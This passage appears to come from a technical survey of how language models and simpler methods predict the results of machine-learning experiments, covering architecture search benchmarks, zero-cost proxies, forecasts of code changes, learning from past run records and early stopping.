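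The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of the architectures found on NAS-Bench-201. GENIUS is the earlier system in which GPT-4 proposes architectures, and AG-Net is a specialised search method that does not use a language model.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Searcher | 94.20 | 72.96 | 46.51 |
| LM-Searcher with scrambled scores in the history | 93.87 | 71.89 | 46.25 |
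| Fine-tuned to write new strings instead of choosing | 92.16 | 69.51 | 42.53 |
| GENIUS | 93.79 | 70.91 | 44.96 |
| AG-Net | 94.37 | 73.51 | 46.42 |
| Best in the benchmark | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |

In the same study, random search reached 72.07% on CIFAR-100. LM-Searcher scored 0.9 points higher, while the version that wrote its own architecture strings scored 2.6 points lower than random search. The same language model was therefore much more useful for ranking candidates than for inventing them. Unlike LM-Searcher, AG-Net found the best architecture on both CIFAR datasets.

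Outside image classification, LM-Searcher beat regularised evolution, a standard evolutionary search, by 0.6 BLEU on a German–English translation task and practically tied with it on speech recognition. Replacing the digits with the names of the operations and fine-tuning on 1,000 more examples raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to the maximum of 73.51%, but lowered the translation score from 34.02 to 33.05 BLEU, about the same as random search.

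### Reading a network's code and writing a number

Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, trained a language model of only 300 million parameters to predict numbers directly. Its input is a network in ONNX, a standard file format that lists every operation and connection. An encoder already trained on ordinary text and code converts the file into vectors, and its weights stay fixed. A decoder learns to write the prediction as a sign, an exponent and a few digits, so that 72.5 becomes 725 × 10<sup>−1</sup>, which works for quantities of any size. The model also learned to predict the memory use of programs and the speed of GPU code.

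Akhauri and colleagues tested the language model on five families of networks from NDS. They gave it 16 labelled architectures from each of three families (NASNet, Amoeba and PNAS) and 100 from DARTS. Its average Kendall's tau was 0.461. The previous best method, FLAN, which combines a graph neural network with zero-cost proxies, had 0.459, and a plain graph neural network had 0.429. The language model beat FLAN on two families and lost on three, so this is a tie. The tie is still notable because graph networks are designed to process this kind of structure, while the language model works from plain text.

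The language model had more to learn from than the 16 labels. Its training data came from a collection of about 520,000 architectures with known accuracies, most of them in other search spaces. The parameter count needs no training, and its average tau on the same five families is 0.364, based on the figures Lai and colleagues report. On DARTS, its tau is 0.493, compared with 0.528 for the language model.

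Akhauri and colleagues also gave the task to a general-purpose model, GPT-5-Thinking, with up to about 50 solved examples in the prompt. More examples helped, but its rank correlation stayed below that of the small trained model on all four datasets in this comparison. The largest prompts had about 270,000 tokens and cost 31 cents per prediction. The same amount would rent a processor for long enough to make 45,000 predictions with the small model.

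This test of prompting is more recent than the GPT-4 study, but its format put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. Each example took roughly 5,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for each translation network in the GPT-4 prompt. Shorter descriptions would have left room for many more examples.

### Code embeddings as inputs to a predictor

A language model can also supply only the description of a network and leave the prediction to a separate model. In *Towards Code-Oriented LM Embeddings for Surrogate-Assisted Neural Architecture Search*, Somu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) converted each architecture into a few lines of PyTorch, the programming library most AI researchers use. They fed this code to CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for programming, without fine-tuning it. Averaging the model's internal activations over the text gives a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. A standard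 statistical method compresses the list to 128 numbers, and a small neural network learns to rank architectures from those.

On NAS-Bench-201, the average tau over 100 trials was 0.463 with 14 labelled architectures, 0.547 with 55, 0.620 with 220, 0.703 with 879 and 0.797 with 3,516. PyTorch code worked better than ONNX text, with a tau of 0.707 against 0.678 at 879 labels on a subset of the benchmark. This supports the idea that language models represent a network better in a format they have often seen.

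The size of the language model made little difference. With 3,516 labels, a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama reached 0.806 and ModernBERT, with 0.4 billion parameters, reached 0.792. The larger model should have had a clearer lead if the results depended on deep knowledge of neural networks, so the embedding seems to be mainly a convenient way of turning code into numbers.

The embeddings still helped when Somu and colleagues put them into BANANAS, an existing search algorithm, in place of its usual hand-designed encoding. The number of evaluations needed to come within 1% of the best accuracy fell from 60 to 52 on CIFAR-10, from 200 to 132 on CIFAR-100 and from 200 to 164 on ImageNet16-120. They acknowledge that specialised predictors often reach a higher tau. However, code can describe any network, so a new search space doesn't need a new encoding.

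### The cheap competition

Zero-cost proxies have improved too. *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) passes random noise through an untrained network and measures how many dimensions the activations spread over and how evenly the gradients are distributed. Multiplying the two measurements, with an adjustment for depth, gives a tau of 0.669 on CIFAR-10. In the same comparison, FLOPs had 0.623, and AZ-NAS, an ensemble of several proxies, had 0.712.

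*FENAS* (Mao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a small number of labels. It computes four scores for each network: NASWOT, two gradient-based proxies, and the parameter count. It converts each score to a percentile, adds two combinations of them, and fits a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With 156 labels, it reaches a tau of 0.731 on CIFAR-10. Without the parameter count, the simplest of the four scores, it reaches only 0.656.

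The table compares these results on NAS-Bench-201.

| Method | Labelled architectures | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 0.578 |
| InTrain | 0 | 0.669 |
| AZ-NAS | 0 | 0.712 |
| FENAS | 78 | 0.695 |
| FENAS | 156 | 0.731 |
| FENAS | 469 | 0.757 |
| Code embeddings | 55 | 0.547 |
| Code embeddings | 220 | 0.620 |
| Code embeddings | 879 | 0.703 |
| Code embeddings | 3,516 | 0.797 |

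With 55 labels, the code embeddings ranked architectures slightly worse than parameter count, which needs no labels. They needed 879 labels to do about as well as FENAS did with 78. This is a serious disadvantage, because each label requires training a network, which a proxy is meant to avoid. An obvious next step would be to give the small neural network both the embeddings and the zero-cost scores.

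The low-compute methods do less well where the network's wiring varies. On NAS-Bench-101, Mao and colleagues report a tau of 0.300 for the parameter count and 0.658 for FENAS with 424 labels. CAP, a graph neural network predictor, reached 0.791 with the same share of the benchmark labelled. A language model that reads the full code might help more in a space like this than in NAS-Bench-201.

### How far the scores are comparable

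Small differences in tau between papers mean very little, even on the same benchmark. For NASWOT on the CIFAR-10 results, Mao and colleagues report a tau of 0.433, Zhou and colleagues report 0.571, and Lai and colleagues report 0.604. Some of this variation could come from the random weights and images that NASWOT uses. But FLOPs don't depend on either, and their tau is 0.623 in one paper and 0.541 in another. The papers may differ in which architectures they include, whether they use validation or test accuracy, how they count operations and how they treat ties.

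Only the two kinds of convolution have weights, so an architecture's parameter count depends only on how many of each its cell contains. The count therefore takes just 28 values across the 15,625 architectures, and about one pair in twelve is tied. Switching from tau-a to tau-b would raise the parameter count's score by about 0.025, which is as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

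Label budgets are also hard to compare. The regression language model uses 16 labels after extensive training on other benchmarks, while FENAS uses 78 labels but starts with only its four proxies. Scores from different search spaces are even less comparable. NDS is harder than NAS-Bench-201 for nearly every method, so the regression model's 0.461 on NDS is not evidence that it is worse than the code embeddings, which score 0.620 on NAS-Bench-201.

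A predictor with a high rank correlation may also be of little use in a search. Touayouch and colleagues compared 13 zero-cost proxies on CIFAR-10 and found that NASWOT had the highest Spearman's rho over the whole of NAS-Bench-201, at 0.775. Yet its 200 top-ranked architectures included none of the true top 100, while SynFlow, a gradient-based proxy with a lower rho, found 22 of them. A language model with a high tau could have the same weakness. Studies would be more informative if they reported how many of the best architectures a predictor finds within a fixed budget, along with its regret.

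### Letting the language model write the formula

Lai and colleagues use Bi-EZP to find formulas that combine four zero-cost proxies. The language model GLM-4.7-Flash starts with 20 formulas and writes 20 more in each of 20 rounds, for a total of 420. It writes each new formula from the code of one or two earlier ones, without their scores. Better formulas are more likely to be chosen as parents, so selection guides the search. For each formula, a numerical optimiser tries up to 1,500 settings of the coefficients on 800 labelled architectures, and performance on another 200 determines which formulas are kept.

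On NAS-Bench-201, the method produced a separate formula for each image dataset. Each formula's tau on its own dataset was 0.809 for CIFAR-10, 0.791 for CIFAR-100 and 0.775 for ImageNet16-120. The CIFAR-10 result is slightly higher than the code embeddings reached with 3,516 labels. On the five NDS families, the method's average tau was 0.557, using 500 labels per family.

This approach avoids several weaknesses of asking a language model about each candidate. Scoring another network requires no further queries, and the formula is readable and has none of the run-to-run variation that GPT-4 showed. Because its only inputs are four measurements of each network, it also cannot retrieve a particular network's published results.

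The language model's contribution is less clear. An earlier method, ECP, combined the same four proxies using a fixed type of formula and had a tau of 0.782 on CIFAR-10, so the improvement is 0.027. Lai and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the cause. On the NDS families, EZNAS-A, a formula found by genetic programming without a language model, averages 0.496 in their figures, compared with 0.486 for ECP. Running the same procedure with random changes to the formulas instead of the language model's suggestions would show how much the suggestions help.

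### Could the models have memorised the answers?

NAS-Bench-201 has been public since 2020, and many papers discuss its best architectures. A language model may have been trained on the benchmark's table of results, or at least have learned from those papers that cells full of 3×3 convolutions do well. The model's ranking score would then overstate how well it can judge new designs.

The scrambled-score test in *LM-Searcher* offers some evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised the table could have ignored the false scores and still chosen well, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 71.89%, slightly below random search, so recall apparently contributed little. The test isn't conclusive, because a model might follow the false scores even if it had memorised the true ones. Leaving the scores out would be a useful second control. Another would be to change which digit stands for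 which operation from one search to the next, which would hurt a model that had memorised particular strings but not one that relies on the search history.

Somu and colleagues also gave the code embeddings a harder test, using 2,837 architectures from nine search runs in einspace, a much more open search space introduced in 2024. CodeLlama dates from 2023, so it can't have seen these architectures or their accuracies. Its embeddings still gave a tau of 0.508 with 14 labels and 0.711 with 220, both higher than on NAS-Bench-201. The embeddings can therefore work without memorised accuracies. However, a search produces many closely related architectures, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The accuracies also ranged from 9% to 82.5%, which makes many pairs easy to order.

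Fine-tuned models can also memorise their own training data. In *From Code to Prediction*, Hanouneh, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a network's code and predict which of two datasets it suits better. They used one random seed, and the model got 24 of 30 cases right at its best point in training. They leave tests on unseen architectures to future work, so memorisation of particular networks may explain part of the result.

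A clean test needs architectures whose scores were unpublished when the language model's training data ended. Retraining familiar architectures on new images would not be enough. Lai and colleagues found that a formula fitted to CIFAR-10 accuracies had a tau of 0.786 on CIFAR-100, almost the same as one fitted to CIFAR-100 itself. If good architectures carry over between image datasets this well, a model could rank them well on the new images by repeating a memorised CIFAR-10 ranking. The search space should also be new, and related architectures should all go on the same side of the split.

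Such a test should also include prompting the model for some well-known benchmark results without giving it examples, since answers correct to the second decimal would show that the model had memorized them. The parameter count and an ordinary regression on the same labels should serve as baselines. The test would not have to be very large. For 100 architectures, the tau between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.07, less than half that for the 20 translation networks in the GPT-4 study. Adding a group of strong architectures would show whether the model can also tell good designs apart.

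## Tests of predicting an experiment before it runs

Every candidate in a tabular benchmark comes from a fixed list of designs. AI researchers also change learning rates, training data, loss functions and the training code itself, and no list made in advance covers all the possibilities. A language model can still predict the effect of such a change from a description or the edited code. In recent tests, the strongest models predicted much better than chance, and adding the results of past experiments to the prompt greatly improved their predictions. Their accuracy varied widely from task to task.

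### Predicting the effect of a single change

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) uses eight tasks from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate predictive models. The tasks include recognising dog breeds, predicting New York taxi fares and detecting toxic comments. For each task, the researchers started with a working solution that scored near the middle of the competition's ranking. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to it, then two more changes to each of the new solutions. In one case, Fable 5.1 suggested adding a second text classifier and averaging the two classifiers' predictions, which reduced the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

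Each model also wrote the code for its own ideas, and no run could take longer than 15 minutes. The models produced 288 ideas, of which 269 gave usable results. Half of the prompts asked for an improvement, and the other half asked for a change that looks reasonable but makes the score worse, so that the dataset would contain both good and bad outcomes.

Five models then predicted the new score from the task description, the current code and score, the idea, and the exact code changes. The tasks use different scales, so Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all actual changes on that task. Their main measure is R², the square of the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual changes. It is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for no linear relation.

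| Model | R² | Correlation | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% |

The percentages in the last column are less impressive than they look, because someone who knew only whether each idea was meant to improve or worsen the score would get the direction right about three quarters of the time. On average, about 67% of the ideas meant to improve the score did so, and about 81% of those meant to worsen it did not improve it. The predicting models were not told which kind of idea they were judging, but they could often guess. A proposal to remove useful information from a text classifier, for example, is unlikely to help.

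Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated the size of the changes. When the real change was two standard deviations, the typical prediction was about 1.2 standard deviations for Opus 5.5 and 0.5 for Kimi K3. But any imperfect predictor should show this pattern, because the largest changes are partly due to factors it could not predict. The average real change for a given prediction is more useful for deciding what to run. Dividing R² by the slope of the line that Bansal and colleagues fitted gives a real change of about 0.80 standard deviations for Opus 5.5 and 0.62 for Kimi K3 per standard deviation of predicted change, so by this measure the predictions were somewhat too large.

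Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a table of artificial data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. With only about 34 ideas per task, a few extreme results can change these values a lot. In one dog-breed case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights, which was meant to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

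The models did not favour their own ideas. On average, they rated these 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models did, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. Which model wrote the code also made little difference to the results. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 of the ideas.

The R² of 0.49 probably understates how predictable the results are, because each idea ran only once and some of the unexplained variation is random training noise that no predictor could anticipate. It probably also overstates how well a predictor would do on the ideas of an agent trying to make progress. Such an agent would not deliberately propose harmful changes, so its candidates would be more alike and harder to rank.

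### Adding records of past experiments

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a language model can learn from earlier results. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a world model predicts what will happen after an action. Here the action is a change to an AI experiment, and the language model predicts how much the final result will improve.

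The researchers collected 2,653 records from their own experiments, which took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours. The records come from nine environments, each with a fixed starting recipe and a way of scoring changes to it. In five environments, the task is to train a small language model to predict the next piece of text. In a sixth, it is to train a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words. The other three tasks are improving a model's mathematics through distillation, using reinforcement learning to train a model to write code, and speeding up a model that has already been trained.

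Claude Opus 5 received a description of the environment and the proposed change, and returned its median estimate of the gain. Wang and colleagues compared its predictions with and without past records from the same environment in the prompt. They also gave the records to two simple statistical methods. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar past changes and predicts their median gain. Ridge regression fits a linear formula to features of the changes, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The table shows Spearman's rho on changes that were not in the records.

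| Environment | Records | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Writing code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speed of a trained model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

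The records raised Opus 5's mean rho from 0.506 to 0.774. Unlike the GPT-4 study, this experiment includes a control, an ordinary regression fitted to the same examples. In most environments, both simple methods ranked changes better than Opus 5 did without records, so a few hundred past results were more useful for ranking than the model's general knowledge of AI research. Opus 5 with records beat both methods in every environment, which suggests that it was combining the records with that general knowledge. The test also largely avoids the memorisation problem of public benchmarks, because the outcomes came from the researchers' own runs rather than a published table.

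Records from other environments also improved predictions. For each of the five small language models, Wang and colleagues gave Opus 5 a set of 244 records from the other four and asked it to predict the effects of 71 changes. They removed those changes, and any close equivalents, from the records. The mean rho rose from 0.628 to 0.729. Rho rose in all five cases, but the 95% interval for the increase excluded zero in only three. The environments are fairly similar, since all five train small models on the same kind of task and score them with the same ten tests. It is unknown whether the records would help as much with a very different model or a much larger one.

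The simple methods did poorly in this second test, with a mean rho of 0.36 for nearest neighbours and 0.25 for ridge regression. An example from Nanochat, a small open-source language model, shows why. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, an optimizer (an algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates). Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of error in predicting text. But Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon, and the change made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had the starting recipe in its prompt and, even without past records, predicted that the model would get worse by 0.035.

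### Choosing which experiments to run

Wang and colleagues also tested how well each method chooses experiments. They divided the test changes into random groups of 16, had each method choose three from each group, and calculated regret using the best of the three. The table shows average regret across the five small language models, using records only from the other environments.

| Method | Regret (BPB) |
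|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0111 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0049 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0046 |
| Opus 5 without records | 0.0025 |
| Opus 5 with records | 0.0012 |

The records cut Opus 5's regret by 52%. This was an improvement of only 0.0013 BPB, because even without the records its regret was less than a quarter of that of random choice. The standard deviation between repeated runs of the same starting recipe was larger, at 0.003 to 0.006 BPB. With records from the same environment, regret fell by an average of 58%.

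A better overall ranking did not always lead to better choices. In the environment that measures speed, Opus 5 with records had a higher rho than the nearest-neighbour method (0.88 compared with 0.62), but it also had higher regret (2.53 tokens per second compared with 1.62).

Wang and colleagues then simulated a longer search on OLMo3-100M using recorded results. In each of eight rounds, 16 new changes became available and each method chose three, for a total of 24 experiments. The results from each round went into the prompt for later rounds. Compared with starting with no records, starting with 244 records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and starting with 244 from other environments raised it by 11.6%. These are averages over only five simulated searches, which all drew on the same pool of 231 changes.

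The benefit also depends on already having the records. An experiment in this environment took about 18 GPU-hours on average, so producing the initial 244 records would take about 4,400 GPU-hours, while the 24 selected experiments would take about 430. Collecting the records for a single search would not be worthwhile, but an AI company that has kept its past results, including the failures, can reuse them at little extra cost. Scoring 16 candidates with Opus 5 cost about $6.30, or 5% of the cost of a typical experiment.

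Records helped much more than extra reasoning. On the OLMo3-100M test, increasing Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting raised rho from 0.609 to 0.648. Adding records at the lowest setting raised it from 0.609 to 0.892. Wang and colleagues also tried 13 language models, and the worst model with records (0.638) did slightly better than the best without them (0.621). However, the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.78 on the same test, so a weak language model can use records less effectively than a very simple program.

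Extra reasoning may be more useful on unfamiliar tasks. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, where the models had no past records, raising Opus 5.5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its R² from 0.35 to 0.49, but more effort made little difference for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

### Training a small model on logged runs

When there are too many records to fit in a prompt, researchers can train a model on them. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs that research agents had written for 17 Kaggle tasks, along with each program's real output. More than half of the programs had crashed, so the model had many failures to learn from.

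MLE-World reads a program, a list of installed software, an overview of the data and the time limit. It predicts what the program would print, including error messages, training progress and the validation score. Ko and colleagues tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same tasks. Another language model judged that the predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models that had not been trained on the logs.

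Its predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one in 78.1% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the same larger model. Much of this advantage came from information about the normal scores for each task. A baseline that used only the most common past result for the task was within 5% in 55.2% of cases. GPT-4 had a similar advantage over the supernets in the translation study because its prompt included the scale of the scores.

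On three tasks outside its training data, MLE-World's output matched in 53.3% of cases, compared with 42.1% for the best larger model. Its lead shrank from 37 percentage points on the original tasks to 11, so most of what it had learned was specific to those tasks.

Ko and colleagues also used the model to guide a research agent on those original tasks. At each step, the agent wrote four programs and used the predictions to choose which to run or how to combine them. Without MLE-World, the agent's average result after 12 hours was better than about 45% of the competition's entries, compared with 47% to 52% when it used MLE-World, depending on how it used the predictions. Only the largest of the five improvements was more than twice its standard error.

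The model's predictions were more accurate when it assigned them a high probability. In a second version of the search, the agent skipped many of the runs with confident predictions and used the predicted output instead. This cut execution time by 30% to 40%, and the results were about as good as before.

### Choosing between two ideas

A model can also compare two candidates without estimating the gain from either. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs of research ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. An idea counted as better if it won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. On 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than GPT-4.1's training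 data, the system chose correctly 77% of the time.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and several other models scored about 50%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but they counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same idea when they reversed the order of the ideas. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule. The models may therefore have had some ability that the test did not show because their answers were inconsistent.

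In a smaller test on 45 pairs, the system got 29 right, and the majority vote of five experts got 22. The system also chose correctly in 21 of 33 cases involving unpublished ideas. This is better evidence that it can judge new research, but the sample is small, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

Pairs from published papers pose a further difficulty. Authors usually compare their own method with weaker alternatives, so a model could do well by recognising which idea was the authors' own. For each of many such shortcuts, Wen and colleagues compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner with its accuracy on the remaining pairs. Accuracy averaged 81.3% in the first group and 68.5% in the second, so the system seems to have relied partly on these shortcuts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative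 Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat leading general-purpose models at this kind of comparison.

Comparing finished programs is harder than these results might suggest. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 18,438 pairs of agents' solutions to 26 machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better program 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always chose the more complex one. Giving the model a written report on the data helped, but a report on the wrong dataset did not. When the model ranked a whole list of programs, its rho was only about 0.23.

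Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, got somewhat better results with newer models, which chose correctly in 65% to 67% of pairs. Combining the reasoning of three models raised this to 69%. Showing the model more of the previous solutions and their scores also helped, in line with Wang and colleagues' findings. Letting an agent run small pilot experiments before choosing raised accuracy to between 79% and 84%.

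### Changes to architecture

None of these studies clearly shows whether language models predict architecture changes better or worse than other changes. Wang and colleagues included changes to architecture, training objectives and optimizers, but report only combined results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts a similar collection of experiments by type, but its main accuracy figures also combine all types. Of its 218 changes to ordinary language models, 115 mainly concerned architecture, such as the widths of individual layers or how much of the earlier text each layer can use. Since architecture makes up about half of such a collection, the good overall results are unlikely to come only from easy predictions about learning rates, but accuracy could still differ considerably between architecture and other changes.

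Pairwise comparisons provide some indirect evidence. In Zheng and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 62.8% of the time when two programs used different algorithms and 60.7% when they used versions of the same one, which suggests that small variations on a design are slightly harder to judge. Wen and colleagues found that their system was right in 81.2% of pairs in which the winning idea was more focused on new architectures, and in 73.5% of the others, so it may be mildly biased towards architectural novelty. Researchers who have records like these could easily test this directly by calculating the rank correlation separately for each type of change.

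### What an imperfect ranking is worth

A simple model can translate these correlations into the number of experiments that a predictor saves. Suppose an agent has *n* candidate changes. Their true gains *G* follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted gains also follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ with the true ones. Let *Z* be the predicted gain, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two quantities are jointly normal, the expected true gain for a given prediction lies on a straight line:

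$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid Z] = \mu + \rho\sigma Z.$$

The agent runs the candidate with the highest prediction. Let *m*<sub>n</sub> be the average value of the largest of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected gain of the chosen candidate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \mu + \rho\sigma m_n.$$

A perfect predictor, with a correlation of 1, would achieve μ + σ*m*<sub>n</sub>. A predictor with correlation ρ therefore achieves a fraction ρ of the perfect predictor's advantage over an average candidate. Bansal and colleagues write this fraction as the square root of R², which is 70% for Opus 5.5.

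An agent without a predictor could run *k* random candidates and keep the best, for an expected gain of μ + σ*m*<sub>k</sub>. This equals the expected gain from running only the predictor's top choice among *n* candidates when *m*<sub>k</sub> = ρ*m*<sub>n</sub>. For 16 candidates and a correlation of 0.7, ρ*m*<sub>16</sub> is 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24, which lies between *m*<sub>5</sub> (1.16) and *m*<sub>6</sub> (1.27). Running the predictor's top choice is therefore as good as running five or six random candidates and keeping the best.

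The next table gives the equivalent number of random runs for other cases.

| Correlation | 16 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 2 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| 0.5 | about 3 | about 6 | about 12 |
| 0.7 | 5–6 | 15–16 | about 53 |

A larger pool of candidates can make up for a weaker predictor. Using a predictor with a correlation of 0.5 to choose from 100 candidates is about as good as using one with a correlation of 0.7 to choose from 16. Agents can easily propose more ideas, so this is useful as long as the additional ideas are as varied and as good as the first ones.

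Under the same assumptions, rank correlations and pairwise accuracies can also be converted into ordinary correlations. The following values are rough, especially for the pairwise tests, which were easier because they left out ties or near-ties.

| Test | Reported result | Approximate correlation | Equivalent random runs, from 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% of pairs | 0.35 | 2–3 |
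| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 63.6% of pairs | 0.41 | 2–3 |
| Wang and colleagues, no records | rho 0.506 | 0.52 | 3–4 |
| Bansal and colleagues, Opus 5.5 | R² 0.49 | 0.70 | 5–6 |
| Wang and colleagues, records from other environments | rho 0.729 | 0.75 | 6–7 |
| Wen and colleagues, published ideas | 77% of pairs | 0.75 | 6–7 |
| Wang and colleagues, records from the same environment | rho 0.774 | 0.79 | 7–8 |

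The regrets that Wang and colleagues measured can be used to check the model. When it is extended to three choices from 16, with σ estimated from random choice, the model predicts an expected regret on OLMo3-100M of about 0.003 BPB without records and 0.001 with records from the same environment. These are close to the measured values of 0.0028 and 0.0007. In the environment that measures speed, the model predicts a regret of about 1.3 tokens per second without records, but the measured regret was 3.6, little better than the 4.3 of random choice. One likely reason is that configurations that failed a quality check were counted as having zero speed, which makes the distribution of gains very different from a bell curve.

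The model could also fail if most ideas do almost nothing and a rare one helps enormously. A predictor's value would then depend on whether it identifies the rare idea, and its correlation over the other ideas would be weak evidence of that.

Another assumption is that the correlation measured in a test also holds for the candidates in a real search. If the predictable differences between candidates are only half as large, while the unpredictable ones stay the same, a correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.44. The first choice from 16 is then only about as good, on average, as the best of two or three random runs. The correlation for Opus 5.5 could easily fall this way in a real search, since half of the ideas in its test were meant to be harmful. A fall could also happen late in a search, when the remaining candidates are all fairly good. Sixteen variations on one idea also offer less to choose from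 than 16 independent ideas.

The formula gives the advantage over an average candidate, so the chosen experiment may still make things worse if most candidates are bad. With 16 candidates and a correlation of 0.7, if the average candidate loses 1.5 standard deviations, even the predictor's first choice has an expected loss.

Accounting for random variation between training runs strengthens the case for the predictor. The comparison assumes that an agent that runs five or six experiments can tell exactly which idea is best, but a worse idea may win through a lucky run. Noise in the measured results also lowers their correlation with the predictions, so the predictor may estimate an idea's true effect better than the test suggests.

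Finally, the model assumes that the candidates do not depend on the predictor. If an agent learns to propose whatever the predictor rates highly, it will tend to find candidates that the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues found that a predictor with a fixed set of records eventually ranked such proposals less accurately than chance.

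## Tests of predicting a run from its beginning

The forecasts in the previous tests were made before any training. A researcher can also start a run, look at its first results and then decide whether to finish it. This takes more compute than predicting from a description or code, but much less than full training. In recent tests, language models forecast the rest of a smooth learning curve about as well as the best curve-fitting program, and did better than it on noisy curves. But for choosing which runs to finish, continuing the runs that were ahead often worked as well as forecasting.

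### Early stopping and learning curves

The simplest method is early stopping, which trains every candidate for part of the planned time and ranks them by their scores so far. Successive halving repeats this, dropping the worse half of the candidates after each round and training the rest for longer. Both methods favour candidates that learn quickly, so they may discard one that starts slowly but would have scored highest after full training.

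Learning-curve extrapolation tries to avoid this by forecasting each candidate's final score from its learning curve, the record of its loss or accuracy during training. For example, the architecture search in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) fits a power law to the loss every 30 seconds:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(t) = a\,t^{-b} + c$$

Here *t* is training time, *c* is the level that the loss approaches, and *a* and *b* determine how far above *c* the loss starts and how quickly it falls. The program extends the curve to the end of the run and aborts the run if the predicted final loss is worse than the best on record by more than a set margin. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) instead uses the first few epochs to correct a zero-cost proxy, so it doesn't need fully trained examples.

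Early stopping can also replace a supernet. Each candidate then trains its own weights, so its score isn't affected by sharing weights with other candidates. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that random search with early stopping led to a 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method that uses shared weights. Random search with shared weights did better than both.

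White, Zela and colleagues (2021), in *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?*, compared 31 predictors and found low tau for shared weights. The best learning-curve method, one of the simplest, added up the training losses so far. They then tested architectures that differed from a few good ones in at most three details. Predictors that had learned from other architectures became much less accurate, while learning-curve methods did about as well as before. This is useful late in a search, when most candidates are close variants of each other.

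Early stopping still requires some separate training for every candidate. In the hospital search, stopping 30 separately pretrained candidates at 20% and finishing only one would take about 200 GPU-minutes, compared with 59 for the supernet. Early stopping is therefore better suited to a shortlist than to thousands of candidates. But it works for changes to the optimizer or the training data, which a supernet does not cover.

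### The Tea Leaves benchmark

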